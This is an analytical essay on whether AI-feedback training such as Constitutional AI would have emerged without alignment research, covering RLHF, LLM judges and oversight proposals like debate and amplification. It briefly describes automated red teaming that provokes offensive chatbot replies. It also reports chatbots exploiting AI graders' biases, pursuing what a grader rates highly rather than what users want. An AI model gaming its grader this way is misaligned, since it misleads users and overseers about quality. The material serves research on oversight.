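# Whether AI-feedback training would have arrived without alignment research

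## What AI feedback is and what the counterfactual question asks

AI feedback is the use of an AI model's judgments, instead of human ones, to train a model. The judgment can be a label, a comparison, a critique, a score, or a decision to keep or drop a piece of text. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude once paid people for nearly all of this work, but now give much of it to models. In December 2022, alignment researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a full method for it called Constitutional AI. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Three months later OpenAI released GPT-4, and any strong model of that kind can grade text cheaply. This raises the counterfactual question of whether other people would have developed the technique at about the same time without alignment research.

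### How developers train a chatbot

Developers first pretrain a language model, which means training it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a large pretrained model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush and then rambled about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn the model into a usable assistant.

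The standard recipe for post-training took shape at OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Then, for some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers from best to worst. Each ranking contains between six and 36 pairs of answers, and each pair yields a human preference label, a record of which answer a person preferred. These labels are noisy; two of OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

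On these labels the team trained a second model, known as a preference model or reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and gives back a single number, *r*. The gap between two numbers stands for the chance that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises a response's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the preference model to fit these probabilities to the labels as closely as possible.

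The last step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot answers new prompts (about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the preference model scores each answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from where it began, because the preference model only approximates human preferences, and a chatbot trained hard enough against it will produce text that scores well without being better. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

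No person reads the answers as they are produced in that last step. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constitutional AI* that RLHF had therefore already gone some way towards AI supervising AI. Still, a preference model of this sort does not count as AI feedback, because it only extends judgments that people made. AI feedback requires a model to make those judgments.

### Four jobs a model can take over

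Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Can I freeze milk?" Answer A is: "Yes. Pour a little out first, because milk expands, and shake it after thawing." Answer B is: "Yes, milk freezes at about the same temperature as water." B is true but not very useful. A model can do four different jobs with this question and these answers.

A model can write the examples a chatbot learns to imitate, such as answer A, in place of a contractor. It can write A directly, or it can draft B, criticize B for containing nothing practical, and rewrite it as A. Only the second method involves a judgment. Training one model on another's answers with no judgment in between is usually called distillation, and it is a borderline case of AI feedback.

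A model can filter existing answers. The developers may already have thousands of answers about kitchens, good and bad, written by people or models. They ask a model whether each one helps the person who asked, discard those that don't, such as B, and train on the rest by plain imitation. This needs no preference model or reinforcement learning, so it is the easiest of the four to adopt and perhaps the easiest for a historian to miss.

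A model can give feedback by comparing outputs. It sees A and B together and picks one, and the developers use its choice in place of a human preference label. RLHF with some or all of its human comparisons replaced in this way is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. A statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the change as replacing the probability that a person prefers A to B with the probability that a model does. The rest of the pipeline can stay the same.

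A model can also score outputs during reinforcement learning. When the chatbot produces a new answer about milk, the model might give it eight out of ten, and that score is used directly as the reward, with no preference model in between. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tried this under the name direct-RLAIF and got better results than with ordinary RLAIF. The grading model often uses a rubric, a list of written criteria, which for the milk question might include "mentions that milk expands" and "leaves out needless detail". In the *DRACO* (2026) experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote about five criteria for each attempt at a task and scored another model's attempts against them during training.

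An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that developers prompt to grade or compare text. The same judge can be used for training or for evaluation, meaning tests of a finished model, and the literature tends to treat the two uses together. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), for example, discusses LLM judges and AI feedback under a single heading, as ways to avoid the cost of human annotation. Anyone dating AI feedback needs to separate the two uses. If a team graded its chatbot with a model in early 2023 and published the grades, it was not using AI feedback unless it also used the grades in training, which can be a small further step.

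AI feedback is attractive because it is much cheaper than human feedback. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and one from a strong model at under a cent. At those rates, one comparison for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 ranking prompts would cost at least $33,000 from people and less than $330 from a model. However, *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) lists three known biases of LLM judges, which are towards longer answers, models similar to themselves, and whichever answer comes first. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased.

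Perhaps for that reason, human labels are still in use. The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 shows that Anthropic was still using crowd workers for "preference selection", although Anthropic (2026) also lists synthetic data from other models among the training material for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026. The question is how a large part of the work moved from people to models, and why it moved when it did.

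### Whether, when and in what form

People who ask if AI feedback "would have happened anyway" can mean at least three things.

The question may be whether AI feedback would exist at all without alignment research. Human labels cost at least a hundred times as much as AI labels, so it is hard to imagine that people with strong language models would never use them to grade training data. I don't expect much disagreement about this, and agreeing on it leaves most of the counterfactual question open.

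They may be asking when AI-feedback training would have arrived without alignment research. Even a technique that is certain to arrive can be delayed by three years, which is a long time in machine learning. The acceleration from a contribution is the time between the date a technique appeared and the date it would have appeared without that contribution. It could be a few weeks or a few years, and it may differ among the four jobs.

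Or they may be asking whether AI feedback would have taken the same form. In Constitutional AI, the model judged by a short list of written principles, and its comparisons covered only harmlessness, while Bai and colleagues kept human labels for helpfulness. None of this is essential to AI feedback. Nine months later, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* used an off-the-shelf model's preferences to train for summarization, helpful dialogue, and harmless dialogue. Other teams might have started with summaries or computer code and never written a list of principles.

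The three are easy to confuse because one paper did so much at once. Constitutional AI introduced the term RLAIF, and Lambert recalls that its title, which also mentions AI feedback, left people confused about how the two ideas were related. He also says Constitutional AI was the example that "kickstarted" the wider field. He may well be right, but that doesn't establish whether the paper was a month or two years ahead of the next team.

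### Three counterfactual worlds

The answer also depends on what one imagines away. There are three sensible choices, and each removes more than the one before.

In the no-paper world, only Constitutional AI is missing. Anthropic never runs the project, but its staff and everyone else carry on with their other work. RLHF exists, ChatGPT comes out in November 2022, and researchers elsewhere keep experimenting with model-written critiques. This world is the easiest to judge because nearly everything that happened up to December 2022 still happens in it. One can look for other teams that were close to the same method and estimate how long they would have taken.

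The no-oversight world lacks all oversight research, the part of alignment research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check, often with help from other AI systems. Constitutional AI is oversight research by its own description, since its first stated motive is to have AI help supervise other AI. This world also lacks older proposals such as debate, in which two models argue in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to evaluate work too hard for them alone. RLHF remains as a way to train on judgments that people can make unaided.

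RLHF and oversight research are hard to separate. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) looks back on his RLHF work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He writes that he had long been interested in amplification, but every method of that kind had to learn from expensive human evaluations, and most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought even the basic version was impractical. RLHF was partly a way to get the harder work started, and his team later moved on to tasks in which people needed AI help. A counterfactual that keeps RLHF but removes oversight research therefore has to keep one part of a single group's plans and remove another.

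The no-alignment world lacks all alignment research and the RLHF work that people did for alignment reasons. It therefore lacks InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team. ChatGPT probably would not have appeared in the same form and on the same date, since OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods.

This is by far the hardest of the three to judge. RLAIF is RLHF with AI feedback in place of human feedback, so to guess when RLAIF would have arrived, we first have to guess when RLHF would have. RLHF did have other roots. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work that used human feedback as a reward in dialogue, translation, story writing and other fields. We can only guess whether one of those lines of work would have become a general method for training chatbots, and how soon, because that would have depended on a decade of research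 that nobody did.

The usual way to check such a guess is to look for people who did the same thing independently, but the people involved here were too closely connected to provide that check. Christiano is confident that RLHF would have come sooner or later. In the comments on his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he says that John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good regardless. A commenter replies that Schulman had safety motives as well, and that before ChatGPT no lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF pipeline, unless one counts Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. I think the commenter has the stronger evidence. Christiano may still be right, but we can't establish that from the record.

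Christiano thinks that in the most likely world without RLHF, cruder substitutes work about as well, such as imitation of good dialogues. Somebody would have had to produce or select those dialogues, and a model could have done either. So a world without alignment research might have used AI feedback as filters quite early but gone without AI preference labels for years. Strong models might also have arrived at a different date, because ChatGPT drew so much money into the field. Christiano guessed that its release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the commenter guessed eight to sixteen.

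### Three positions, and why they matter

On one view, strong models were enough to bring about AI-feedback training. Once a model could grade text cheaply and tolerably well, every lab that paid for labeling had a reason to use it, and oversight research had very little effect on when that happened.

A second view is that oversight research made the technique arrive sooner. People who worried about supervising systems more capable than humans had a reason to build it before models were good enough to make it an obvious saving.

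On the third view, someone would inevitably have trained models on model-generated labels even without alignment research, but they might not have used written principles or aimed to make the models harmless.

The last answer is mainly about form and is compatible with either of the others. The first two disagree about timing, and the motives that Bai and colleagues give do not settle that disagreement. They want to supervise future AI, but they also want to avoid collecting new human labels whenever the objective changes, which would appeal to any product team.

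The outcome of the dispute affects both credit and blame. Suppose oversight research brought AI feedback forward by a year. Its supporters can then claim a year of cheaper training against harmful answers. Its critics can blame it for a year of cheaper, more saleable chatbots, and for however much those sped up a race the critics would rather have slowed. If the true figure is a month, both claims shrink. Nobody can fairly use the long figure for the credit and the short one for the blame. The commenter who disputed Christiano's account of RLHF made a similar complaint, that people had defended the work as something that might well not happen without them, which was hard to reconcile with the later defense that others would have done it anyway.

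Alignment research can still have had an effect even if AI-feedback training would have happened anyway, though both sides sometimes suggest otherwise. Most research matters by making things happen sooner or differently. An effect on timing ends once others would have caught up, but an effect on how the training is done can last longer. If no other lab would have thought to train its models on a written list of principles, then the lab that introduced the practice remains responsible for it, good or bad, for as long as it continues.

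## The case that strong models were enough

A company that trains a chatbot needs people to judge tens or hundreds of thousands of answers, and it needs new judgments whenever it changes what it wants from the chatbot. Human judges are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another, so the company is already training on labels it knows are noisy. Once a model agrees with people about as often as people agree among themselves, its labels look no worse than theirs and cost far less. That saving is enough reason for engineers to switch, even if they have no theory about supervising machines smarter than they are.

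If this is right, AI feedback arrived when it did because good enough models went on sale, and alignment research brought it forward by at most the few months between the publication of Constitutional AI and the sale of those models.

### What the prices imply

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google estimated that in 2023 it cost $0.67 to have a person judge which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better, and about $0.06 to have GPT-4 do it. The person's price was based on reading about 304 words at roughly 11 cents per 50 words. GPT-4's price covered two runs, one for each order of the summaries. In each run, it read an 830-token prompt (tokens are words or pieces of words) and wrote a 61-token explanation.

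Suppose a company pays $67,000 for 100,000 human labels, and each labeler picks the better answer 84% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, two labelers agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time, which is how often OpenAI's contractors agreed when labeling data for InstructGPT.

A less accurate model can make up for its mistakes with extra labels. If a label is right with probability *p*, the useful signal in the average of many labels is proportional to 2*p* − 1, while the random scatter shrinks only with the square root of their number. A model with half the signal therefore needs four times as many labels:

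AI labels needed / human labels = (2*p*(human) − 1)² / (2*p*(AI) − 1)²

| Model's accuracy | AI labels needed | Cost at $0.06 each |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 100,000 | $6,000 |
| 75% | 185,000 | $11,100 |
| 65% | 514,000 | $30,800 |
| 60% | 1,156,000 | $69,400 |

The model breaks even at just over 60% accuracy, before setup costs. A model as accurate as people saves 61 cents a label, so if engineers spend $50,000 worth of time writing and testing the grading prompts, it pays for itself after about 82,000 labels. A large developer would reach that number quickly, but a university group might never reach it.

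This result is a slight problem for those who argue that strong models were enough. A model that is right 60% of the time would agree with one of the human labelers only about 57% of the time. The smallest of the three Google models that Lee's team tested agreed with people on 63% of summaries, and the largest on 78%. So on price alone, companies should have switched to AI labels well before models were as good as people, and perhaps well before GPT-4.

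The calculation wrongly treats the model's mistakes as random. If a model picks the longer answer whenever two answers are hard to tell apart, it will repeat that mistake across a million labels, and the chatbot will learn to be long-winded. When the team swapped the two summaries, the smallest Google model stuck with the same position, usually the second, in 56% of cases, and the largest did so in 18%. Developers can cancel this bias by asking twice, once in each order, but only because they know about it.

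A careful developer would therefore wait until the model's mistakes were rare or well understood. That point comes later than the break-even point and is harder to date. The obvious first check is whether the model agrees with people, and many researchers began running it in the spring of 2023.

### The rush that followed GPT-4

In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli of the University of Zurich used GPT-3.5, the cheaper model behind ChatGPT, to label 6,183 tweets and news articles. They began on March 9, 2023, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and shortly after it started selling GPT-3.5 to developers at the beginning of the month. The model received the same instructions they had written for their research assistants. Its tasks included deciding whether a tweet was about content moderation and whether its author wanted to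 repeal a US internet law. Measured against the assistants' labels, ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the workers' price.

The Zurich team suggested that researchers could use such labels to build large training sets. Their study neither cites Constitutional AI nor depends on it. The same economic reasoning applies to choosing the better of two chatbot answers, though that is a different task from sorting tweets into categories. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes several more comparisons with human labelers that soon followed, including one in which GPT-4 beat people at labeling political tweets and one in which even freely available models beat Mechanical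 Turk workers.

Researchers began grading chatbots with GPT-4 almost as soon as they could use it. Before the end of March, a group mostly from the University of California, Berkeley, released a chatbot called Vicuna, had GPT-4 judge it, and announced that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In the same month, Yang Liu and colleagues at Microsoft posted G-Eval, a method in which GPT-4 writes out the steps of an evaluation and then follows them to score a text. On machine-written summaries, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with people's scores, where 1 would mean an identical ordering and 0 no relation.

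The Vicuna group then tested whether its grading method was sound. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-part questions on subjects from roleplay to math and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. When neither side called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, the figures were 66% and 63%. When GPT-4 and a person disagreed, the researchers showed the person GPT-4's reasoning. People found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

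GPT-4 also seems to have been much better at judging answers than the models before it. Zheng and colleagues took answers containing a numbered list and padded them by repeating every item in different words. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. This is good evidence that everyone was waiting for a strong enough model. But when the weaker judges gave a definite verdict, they agreed with people almost as often as GPT-4 did. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, the group's public website for comparing chatbots, they agreed 83% or 84% of the time, against 87% for GPT-4, though they gave fewer definite verdicts.

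Zheng's team doesn't cite Constitutional AI either, but this is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. The team cites an earlier Anthropic paper on RLHF and used Claude as one of its judges, so it was at least familiar with the company's work.

By May 2023, a group based mainly at Stanford had used a model's preferences in training. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to let academics study RLHF without paying for human labels. They built a pool of 13 simulated annotators by prompting several OpenAI models in different ways. The pool agreed with the majority of three crowd workers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth crowd worker. A thousand labels cost $300 from humans and $12 from the pool, or $6 from the version used in training.

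Dubois and colleagues built a simulator for choosing between training methods, which a researcher would then apply to human data. They deliberately reversed a quarter of its labels to reproduce the problems of training on human labels, because GPT-4 was too consistent to do so. Too much training on human labels made chatbots worse, but labels from a single GPT-4 prompt produced no such decline, so a researcher using them would have concluded that it was safe to train for much longer than it was. The simulator ranked methods in almost the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.98.

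Lee's team at Google ran the direct test in September. They trained one chatbot on human preferences and another on preference labels generated by PaLM 2, Google's language model. For summaries, people preferred the AI-trained version to the starting model 71% of the time and the human-trained version to the starting model 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When people compared the two trained versions directly, they had no clear preference. On conversations that invited harmful answers, people rated 88% of the AI-trained model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-trained model and 64% for the starting model.

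Some of the improvement came from longer answers. After the team corrected for length, the two win rates for summaries fell by the same amount, to 59% and 61%, so length accounted for no more of the improvement with AI labels than with human ones.

The reported agreement between PaLM 2 and human annotators looks slightly better than it should. The model matched human labels on 78% of summary pairs, which the team compared with a 73–77% agreement rate between people. But they tested the model only on pairs where the human annotator was highly confident, while the range for people was an estimate for the whole dataset. The training results are better evidence because they don't depend on this comparison.

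### From grading to training

This work supports the case less than its volume suggests, because much of it was evaluation rather than training. Vicuna's developers used GPT-4's ratings to report how good their chatbot was, but they trained it on conversations that people had shared online. G-Eval and MT-Bench scored finished texts.

A supporter of the strong-models view can reply that the step from using a model's judgments for evaluation to training on them is small. Asking GPT-4 to choose between two answers ten thousand times produces ten thousand preference labels, which anyone with working RLHF software can train on. *AlpacaFarm* shows how quickly a university group could take that step in 2023. Still, there are technical reasons to treat the two uses differently.

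Evaluations often compare answers from different models, and one answer may be much better than the other. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people almost 100% of the time when two models were far apart in quality, but only about 70% of the time when they were close. In RLHF, both answers usually come from the same model, so they tend to be close. The same group happened to test something similar when they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked GPT-4 and Claude to judge each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and Claude 24%. This was a harsh test, because the answers were sometimes so alike that people couldn't tell them apart either, but training involves a lot of pairs like that.

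Training also amplifies a judge's mistakes, because the chatbot learns to exploit them. The *AlpacaFarm* experiments give some idea of how much this matters. They started with a chatbot whose answers crowd workers preferred to those of an older OpenAI model 44% of the time. Training on human labels raised this to 55%. Training on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt raised it to only 50%, about half the gain, even though that prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Training on the deliberately noisy labels did not improve the rate, which was 43% afterward.

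Of the two studies that trained on model preferences, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* found no loss in quality from replacing people, and *AlpacaFarm* found a moderate one. The *AlpacaFarm* comparison may be a little unfair to GPT-4, since the people who judged the final chatbots came from the same small pool of crowd workers that had supplied the human labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* also found that small differences in the AI judge could matter. When an improved grading prompt raised the judge's agreement with people from 76% to 78%, people preferred the resulting summaries 59% of the time. That was a single comparison between two models, but it suggests that developers training on AI labels had reason to work on the prompt, and perhaps to wait for a better model.

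The citations matter more for the counterfactual question. Both teams that trained on a model's preferences cite Constitutional AI. The Zurich and Berkeley teams don't cite it, but they did only labeling and evaluation, not training. So none of these studies is a clear example of a team reaching RLAIF without having heard of it from Anthropic.

Dubois and colleagues mention Constitutional AI mainly to explain how their project differs. Anthropic wanted a better chatbot, but they wanted a realistic simulation of human labelers, including the noise in their labels. Lee's team gives Anthropic much more credit. They call its paper the first effort to explore RLAIF and present their own as adding the comparison between AI and human labels that it left out.

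Lee's team also makes the cost argument almost exactly as its supporters would. They write that human labels are expensive and that recent work, including the Zurich study, has found that models agree well with human judgment, so model-generated labels may be a viable substitute. This reasoning doesn't depend on Constitutional AI, which is what we'd expect if strong models were enough. This isn't proof, because an idea often seems obvious to people who have already read it, and we can't tell from the finished paper whether, without Constitutional AI, the team would have run the experiment in September 2023, a year later, or at all. Some teams were training on model judgments before they could have read Anthropic's paper, and their work would be better evidence.

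### How far the grades can be trusted

The argument also relies on models being "reliable" judges, but their reliability depends heavily on what they are judging. In 2023, GPT-4 was good at judging which answer people would like but poor at judging arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues gave it ten math questions with two answers each, in both orders, and in 14 of 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer as correct. One question asked for the total price of some books. GPT-4 could work out the correct total, $280, when given only the question, but when it saw a chatbot's answer of $295, it listed the right subtotals and then added them up to $295. The failures fell to three in 20 when GPT-4 solved each problem first and was given its solution as a reference.

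*JudgeBench* (2024) tested this weakness more widely, using pairs of answers in which one was objectively right and the other wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the right answer in 75% of math pairs and 60% of coding pairs, but only 54% of reasoning pairs and 51% of knowledge pairs. Guessing would give about 50%. Models in 2026 can answer far more of these questions and can presumably judge the answers better. But a judge like GPT-4o would have been a bad source of training labels for factual accuracy in 2024, a year after the cost argument had supposedly been settled.

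Some biases have lasted longer. In 2023, the Berkeley group found strong evidence that AI judges favor first and longer answers, but couldn't determine whether they favor their own. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* listed the same three biases in 2026. The harm can extend beyond style. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes findings that basic RLAIF made chatbots more harmless but sometimes less correct, which led one group to combine human and AI feedback.

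Judging research is harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Human researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had been confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The team estimates that another researcher would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Nearly all the others scored close enough to 50% that their results may have been due to chance.

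With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so the benchmark provides little evidence about which model is best. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also objected that neither side had made much effort. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable used few tokens and had no web search. More effort might change the scores, but a newer generation of models did not. In Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project, also found leading models quite bad at predicting which papers would gather citations fastest, although its researchers suspect that citations are a poor measure of good research.

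*TASTE* also exposes a weakness in the test that the cost argument uses, which treats a model as good enough once it agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other. Before discussion, the human researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Random guessing would have agreed with them 50% of the time, so it would nearly have passed the test. The test makes sense when people mostly agree and their remaining differences are noise, but it fails on questions so hard that people don't agree either, which are the questions that oversight research is about.

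Even on ordinary tasks, optimizing for an AI grader's approval may cause problems that an agreement rate doesn't measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's newest model is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly but poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, and it doesn't establish that AI feedback in training was the cause. However, one would expect this kind of failure from a chatbot trained too hard against a judge with slightly wrong preferences.

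None of this would have stopped a company in 2023 from using GPT-4 to choose between two recipes or two summaries, but it does limit what the cost argument can explain. Cheap, strong models gave developers a reason to automate judgments that crowd workers had been making well enough, but much less reason to automate judgments about difficult proofs, long research reports or subtle deception, because developers couldn't easily tell whether the model was any good at them.

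### Whether people stopped buying human labels

Spending on human judgments did not collapse soon after 2023, though it should have if only price and agreement mattered. Gilardi and colleagues had expected cheap labels to disrupt at least part of the business of platforms such as Mechanical Turk. But Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data to AI developers, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, and that its rival Scale AI had $870 million. Anthropic was still paying crowd workers to choose between answers in June 2026.

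These totals are a rough guide because they cover much more than preference labels. Developers also pay people to write difficult problems, solve them, and review a model's work in specialized fields, and growth in this expert work could easily hide a fall in spending on simple comparisons. A cheaper substitute also does not always reduce what a company spends. In the earlier example, the company saved $61,000 on 100,000 labels by switching to an equally accurate model. It could keep the money or buy about 1,200 specialist opinions at $50 each on the questions where its model was least reliable.

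Researchers have divided the work in much the same way. *Multimodal Cognitive Reframing Therapy via Multi-hop Psychotherapeutic Reasoning* (2025) used GPT-4 to grade AI therapists on empathy, logic and guidance, citing earlier findings that its ratings agreed well with people's. Two psychotherapists were also hired to check. Lee's team, whose results are the best evidence that AI labels can replace human ones, still recommended that trained human experts remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

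The survival of the human-data business counts against the view that models made human judgment unnecessary. It counts much less against the narrower claim that, once GPT-4 was on sale, somebody would soon have used it to replace crowd workers who were choosing between ordinary chatbot answers. That claim still looks strong. It covers the part of AI feedback where people could easily check the model's work, and where a developer could discover that the model was good enough by comparing a few thousand of its labels with labels already on file.

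## The case that oversight research brought AI feedback forward

On cost grounds alone, a company has no reason to work on AI feedback until models grade well enough to save it money. Oversight researchers were worried about future systems, so they worked on AI-assisted supervision for years while models were still too weak for it to save money. When models improved, these researchers already knew what they wanted to try. On this view, without them, AI feedback would have arrived only after somebody noticed the saving and worked out a method from scratch.

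Paul Christiano, who worked on most of the early proposals, explained the worry behind them to Filan, an AI safety podcast host, in December 2021. He expected machines eventually to do almost all of the important thinking. If they wanted the wrong things, he said, it would be as if there were ten bad employees for every person. He put the chance that AI would take over most jobs at 5–10% within ten years and perhaps 50% within 40. Someone with those expectations can justify working on supervision that may have no commercial use for decades.

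### Supervision for models that did not exist yet

The line of research begins with RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots and Atari players on goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as doing a backflip. They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, asked which was better, and trained a reward model on the answers. The reward model scored the rest of the agents' behavior, so people judged less than 1% of it. The backflip took about an hour of human feedback. Other researchers had already tried the basic approach on small problems, but the 2017 team reduced the human feedback it required enough to make it practical for deep neural networks on much harder ones.

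"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested RLHF with a program in place of the human judges. The program looked up the true scores of two clips and picked the higher-scoring one, and the rest of the method stayed the same. RLHF can therefore use any judge that can compare two outputs. No language model was good enough to be that judge in 2017, but once one was, replacing people with it required very little invention. This weakens the case for crediting oversight research with AI feedback, unless alignment researchers also get credit for RLHF.

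Two proposals from 2018 dealt with tasks that people cannot judge unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI agents argue in front of a human judge, with each rewarded for winning. In one example, the agents debate where the judge should go on vacation. The first proposes Alaska and the second Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who would never have thought of the passport can still follow the exchange. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

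Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, to show how much a weak judge might gain. Let *H* be a judge that can run only quick checks:

- Alone, the judge can settle a question *q* only if *H*(*q*) settles it.
- If an AI may propose an answer *x*, the judge can settle whether ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), meaning that some answer passes the check.
- If a second AI may then raise an objection *y*, the judge can settle whether ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), meaning that some answer survives every objection.

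Each further round adds another layer, and with enough rounds and perfect play, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The team presented this as an analogy, since real judges and AI systems are far from perfect. They also thought language models were too weak for a proper test, so they used pictures of handwritten digits. An image classifier given only six pixels identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two agents debated the digit by choosing which pixels to reveal.

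A few months later, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model, and combines their answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. The training labels therefore come from a person and a model working together. To save the person's time, the team trained a second model to imitate the person's part and used it to generate the training data.

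Amplification was close to AI feedback in principle, but the experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network, and used a hand-written algorithm in place of a person. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei linked amplification to debate and human feedback and wrote that they had explored all of these methods only "in a preliminary way".

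No company that just wanted a better chatbot would have paid for the 2018 experiments, so they are good evidence that researchers were interested in scaling supervision before there was a commercial reason to do it. They are weaker evidence of a technical contribution. Bai and colleagues cite both 2018 papers in Constitutional AI as proposals for scaling supervision, but their method uses neither debate nor the splitting of questions. They inherited a research goal from the 2018 work, and some of the same people worked on both. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, is an author of the 2017 paper, both 2018 papers and Constitutional AI.

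### The first experiments with language models

Four years later, in November 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues) reported that the field had many promising proposals but "relatively little empirical work to date". Most of the relevant experiments with large language models came that year.

In February, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated red teaming, or attacking a system to find its faults, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. At DeepMind, they prompted a language model with the start of a list of questions to ask someone and collected half a million questions. A chatbot with 280 billion parameters gave offensive replies to 3.7% of them. When they trained the questioning model by reinforcement learning to provoke such replies, it succeeded more than 40% of the time, although 78% of its questions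 contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

A classifier trained on human labels decided which replies were offensive, so the grading still depended on people's judgments. The prompts, however, were now written by a model. One reason Perez and colleagues gave for this was that human annotation is expensive, and a product team would have given the same reason.

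*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, September 2022) presented Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained to follow 23 written rules, such as not offering financial advice. Human raters tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and then recorded whether it had. The team trained a rule model on these records to estimate the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule in a given conversation. The reward in reinforcement learning included these estimates and the scores of an ordinary preference model. The team also used Perez's method to generate hostile questions during training. Sparrow still broke the rules in 8% of conversations where people were trying to make it do so.

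Sparrow's rule model does much the same job as the judge in Constitutional AI, since both apply a written rule to a conversation. Unlike the judge, the rule model learned from human ratings.

### Critics that help human graders

Other researchers kept human graders and tried to help them grade better. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models on human-written critiques to point out flaws in summaries. They asked labelers to find as many flaws as they could, alone or with eight suggestions from the model. Labelers with suggestions found about 50% more flaws. When the model had written the summary itself, labelers found a flaw 78% of the time with suggestions and 54% without.

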